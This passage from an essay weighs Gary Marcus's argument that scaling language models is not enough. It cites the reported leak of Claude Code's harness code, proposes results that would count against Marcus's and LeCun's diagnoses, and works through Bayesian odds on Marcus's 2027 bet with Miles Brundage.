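Marcus can reply that the diagnosis has also led to a successful prediction. In March 2022 he recommended hybrid systems in an article arguing that deep learning was hitting a wall. In November 2026 he said that since late 2023 every company has wrapped its models in conventional programming and that nobody will admit it. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) sets out the case. When Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, the half-million lines were all "harness", the software that passes the model's requests to other programs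 and returns the results. University researchers estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop. As recently as February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that clever new methods don't matter much compared with computing power and data.

This is the strongest success on Marcus's record, because he committed early to a claim that many in the industry disputed. It supports a narrow diagnosis, that enlarging a language model is not enough on its own, which Marcus called the failure of "pure scaling" in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). It gives much less support to the idea that symbolic reasoning is the missing ingredient. Marcus told his interviewer that symbolic AI is really computer programming, and on that definition almost any working product would confirm his view, because every product contains some ordinary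 code. The amount of code in a product also doesn't show how much of the reasoning that code does. As the Infobae columnist explains, the expert systems of the 1980s stored a specialist's knowledge in rules, whereas today the model supplies the knowledge and the harness, which contains no knowledge of the subject, manages permissions, tools and memory. Todd judges that pretraining, the stage that was supposed to stop producing gains, has kept working so far alongside the newer methods.

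There should be some possible result that would count against Marcus's diagnosis. He has come close to naming one by saying that the Riemann proof depended on formal checking. Medicine and business have no such check. If AI systems became reliable at unsupervised work in those fields, with harnesses that contained no medical or business rules, he would have been wrong about the diagnosis as well as a symptom. It would also count against the diagnosis if the harnesses shrank while the systems improved.

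Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027, and the result will test his diagnosis. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Marcus an 85.5% chance of winning. Suppose someone who accepts his diagnosis would have said 95%, and someone who rejects it 70%. If he wins, the odds that his diagnosis is right rise by a factor of about 1.4, but if he loses, they fall by a factor of 6.

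LeCun's driving and dinner-table tests can serve the same purpose for him. If a robot run by a language model cleared the table in an unfamiliar house on its first attempt, that would be strong evidence against his diagnosis. Testing the sceptics' other theory would require different evidence, such as whether the robot stopped when told to.
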